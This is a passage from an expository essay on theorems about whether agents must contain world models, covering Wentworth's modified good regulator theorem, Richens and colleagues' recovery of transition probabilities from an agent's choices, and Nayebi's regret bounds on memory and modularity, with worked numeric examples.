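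Virgo and colleagues contrast their doorstop with a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, and suggest that the two differ in how "intertwined" they are with their environments. A measure of this might exclude the untrained network, whose beliefs change but never affect its actions. They leave the idea for future work.

The theorem also applies when the agent's goal concerns its own state, as when an organism keeps its body temperature steady, though the model is still of the environment. The trade-off for this breadth is that the theorem does not locate the model within the agent at all. The first choice Virgo and colleagues leave to the observer is where to draw the agent's boundary, and ψ depends on the complete state inside that boundary. They suggest that studying every possible boundary could remove the need for an observer, which is feasible for a controller with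 three variables but not for a language model.

### A bottleneck that forces a model

Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) separates two claims that readers of Conant and Ashby often confuse. The weaker claim is that a regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the state of the system and then acts on it. The stronger claim is that the regulator actually does this internally. Wentworth argues that the original theorem supports at most the weaker claim, and presents a modified theorem that gives conditions for the stronger one.

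In the modified version, information arrives in two rounds. The regulator receives data X about the system and keeps a summary M. It then receives Y, which determines what "game" it has to play, and chooses its action from M and Y alone. The theorem needs four conditions:

- The regulator acts optimally.
- It needs information from the first round when it acts.
- M contains as little information as optimal play allows.
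- Whenever two sets of data imply different probabilities for the state of the system, some game has a different best action for each.

Under these conditions, M is the Bayesian posterior (the probability of each state of the system given X), up to a relabelling.

Suppose a room loses either 2 or 3 degrees an hour, each equally likely, and two sensors each report the right value 80 per cent of the time. Later the regulator must choose between betting that the loss is 3 and taking a lottery ticket with a stated chance of winning.

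| Sensor reports | Probability that the loss is 3 | Ticket wins 30% of the time | Ticket wins 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.06 | Ticket | Ticket |
| 2 and 3, or 3 and 2 | 0.5 | Bet | Ticket |
| 3 and 3 | 0.94 | Bet | Bet |

If both tickets can come up, M needs three values, one for each row. Merging two rows would sometimes make the regulator play worse. M also must not record which sensor reported the 3, because that would take about 1.9 bits on average instead of 1.6. If only the 30 per cent ticket ever comes up, two values are enough and the regulator no longer needs the posterior. With a ticket that wins 97 per cent of the time, the regulator needs no memory.

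The proof follows the same steps. Equal posteriors pose the same problem for every Y, so they lead to the same strategy, and a minimal M doesn't distinguish them. Different posteriors require different strategies for at least one Y, so M must distinguish them. (Wentworth assumes that the best strategy is unique, mainly to keep the proof short.)

M is much closer to an internal model than a full cache is, because it keeps only what bears on the system. A full cache violates the third condition, since it keeps every observation whether or not it will matter. A comment below Wentworth's post concludes that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models. For that to follow, training would have to minimise what the network stores, which ordinary transformer training doesn't do directly.

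The theorem can locate the model only because the diagram already contains a bottleneck. It allows any one-to-one encoding within M, so the posterior may be spread over every unit. It also covers only a single transfer of information, so it doesn't describe how M should change from hour to hour. An experimenter could apply the theorem by building the bottleneck, for example by deleting a network's context every hour except for a short note and penalising long notes. The experimenter would then know where to look for the model, but would be studying a system designed for the purpose.

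### Recovering the environment's rules from an agent's choices

Another group of results concerns what can be learned about an environment from an agent's behaviour. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that takes instructions such as "reach state A, then state B", or a choice between two such sequences. The environment has finitely many states, the agent sees them all, and every state is reachable from every other. The depth n is the largest number of steps in a goal. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to this depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

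They prove that the agent's choices determine each transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

| P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.068 |
| 0.7 | 1,001 | 0.1 | 0.022 |
| 0.7 | 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.065 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

An agent's choices on long goals can tightly constrain the transition probabilities even if the agent performs poorly. Choices by an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate at depth 1,001 constrain them about as tightly as a good agent's choices at depth 101. The exception is rare transitions, where the possible error can exceed the probability itself, by a factor of nearly five in the last row. If an agent is competent only at goals it must reach with its next action, its choices don't constrain the transition probabilities at all.

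Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. Still, as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell roughly as 1/√n.

The method needs no access to weights or activations, which Richens and colleagues count as an advantage over interpretability research. They note that when a probe finds a world model, it can be unclear whether the model was in the network, in the probe or partly in each. They also see a risk of circularity in intervention experiments, which rely on the agent behaving sensibly after its representation is altered. An earlier theorem by two of the researchers implies that this kind of adaptability already requires a causal world model.

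Working from behaviour alone is a drawback for finding the model, as it was with Nayebi's estimator. Even a huge lookup table with the right action for every goal and situation would meet the theorem's conditions. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan.

The theorem also doesn't apply to the controllers in Wonham's theory. The integrator in the heated room has one fixed target, so nobody can instruct it to bring about other states. A language model running the heater does accept instructions, but its answers might draw on knowledge it doesn't use to regulate the temperature.

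Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must know when it can't see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the recovery result toward that case, but according to Nayebi, the goals it considers are still fully observed.

### What average performance can reveal

Nayebi's theorems replace the guarantee for every goal with an average over many bets. This is a more realistic requirement, but it leaves an error that more attempts can't remove. His bound for the fully observed case was t/√n + δ/c, apart from a small term, where δ now stands for average regret. The constants depend on a margin γ (here a number, unrelated to Wonham's projection), which measures how far the better bet's chance of winning lies above one half:

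c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ),  t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)).

With 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 0.02, the bound was about 0.05. With a million attempts and γ at its best value of about 0.43, the bound falls to 0.025. More attempts can't bring it below 0.02, because c is always less than 1. An average allows this much error because the agent may bet badly on everything about a few transitions and well on the rest. In the result of Richens and colleagues, by contrast, the error goes to zero as n grows, for any failure rate below 1.

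When the agent sees only part of its environment, Nayebi uses bets on future observations, such as whether the room will be too cold after the heater supplies 2.5 degrees. If 80 per cent of the bets have one side that wins at least three times in four, an agent with an average regret of 0.02 chooses the worse side of those bets less than 4 per cent of the time. An untrained network would not do this, even though its cache contains the relevant errors, so requiring good performance excludes untrained networks, which injectivity alone did not.

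Simple bets don't reveal how confident the agent should be. Nayebi's Proposition 1 uses an environment with four hidden states. The first observation is always the same, and afterwards the agent sees zeros forever with probability r and ones forever otherwise. For any r above one half, the agent should bet on an event if a run of zeros would make it happen, and against it otherwise. An optimal agent therefore makes the same bets when r is 0.6 as when it is 0.9, and no analysis of those bets can recover r.

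Offering lottery tickets solves this problem, as the sensor example suggests. Suppose the agent chooses between the bet on zeros and each of ten tickets, which win 5, 15, 25 per cent of the time and so on up to 95. An optimal agent prefers the bet to six of the tickets when r is 0.6 and to nine when r is 0.9. For K tickets, Nayebi bounds the mean squared error of the estimate by 2δ + 1/(4K²). With ten tickets and an average regret of 0.01, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15.

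Another theorem recovers how these probabilities change after each action and observation, provided the change follows a linear rule. This result comes closest to the update rule that the internal model principle is about. But the recovered rule describes the environment, and the agent might recompute every answer from its stored history instead of applying that rule.

### What a memory must not merge

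Nayebi's Theorem 5 concerns the agent's memory. Two histories can end with the same observation, such as an error of zero, even though the heat loss is 2 in one and 3 in the other. If the heater supplies 2.5 degrees, the first room will be too warm and the second too cold. An agent that remembers only the latest error can't tell these histories apart, so it must bet the same way in both, and any bet that is right in one is wrong in the other.

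Let q be the chance that a randomly drawn pair of histories and a randomly drawn test produce such a conflict. Then

average regret ≥ q·c/2.

If the right bet wins at least three times in four, c is 2/3. An agent whose memory has conflicts in 30 per cent of cases then has an average regret of at least 0.1. Conversely, an agent with an average regret of 0.02 can have conflicts in at most 6 per cent of cases.

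Nayebi uses "memory" to mean any function of the history that is enough to determine the agent's policy. The complete cache qualifies and never merges different histories, so the theorem places no constraint on it, whether or not the network has been trained. The theorem also does not identify a smaller part of the network.

The criterion can rule out a part of the network as the location of the internal model. Suppose an analyst proposes that a group of attention heads holds everything the agent remembers about the weather. If the group's activations would produce conflicts in 30 per cent of cases but the agent's regret is only 0.02, the agent must be using information from elsewhere. The analyst would first have to round the activations, since two histories almost never produce exactly the same numbers, and the result depends on how coarse the rounding is.

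Nayebi also shows that two agents' memories must be relabellings of each other if both agents approach zero regret on the same bets and neither memory makes distinctions that the bets don't require. The second condition again requires minimal storage, so a full cache fails it. Even when both conditions hold, the relabelling can be any one-to-one function, so knowing where one agent keeps a variable wouldn't show where the other does.

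### Modularity without separate parts

Corollary 3 of Nayebi's paper sounds as though it might divide the network after all. It derives "informational modularity" from tests that fall into separate blocks, for example one about temperature and one about humidity. If block i makes up a share pᵢ of the tests, the rate of conflicts within that block is at most

2δ/(pᵢc).

Under the corollary, the memory must preserve the distinctions that matter within each block, but it may mix the blocks together in a single state. Suppose a controller has two units, one holding the sum of temperature and humidity and the other their difference. Every combination of temperature and humidity gives a different pair of values, so the controller has no conflicts in either block. But both units serve both blocks, and removing either unit damages both blocks. The corollary therefore doesn't imply that structural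 clustering would find separate groups of neurons.

Nayebi goes further and expects "modular specialization" to emerge across architectures. That may be true, but it would need an additional reason, such as a penalty on connections during training.

The guarantee is also weak for anything the tests seldom cover. If the average regret is 0.02, c is 2/3, and 95 per cent of the tests are about temperature and 5 per cent about humidity, then conflicts about temperature can occur in at most 6.3 per cent of cases. For humidity, the formula gives a limit of 120 per cent, which rules nothing out. The agent could ignore humidity completely and still meet the corollary's conditions.
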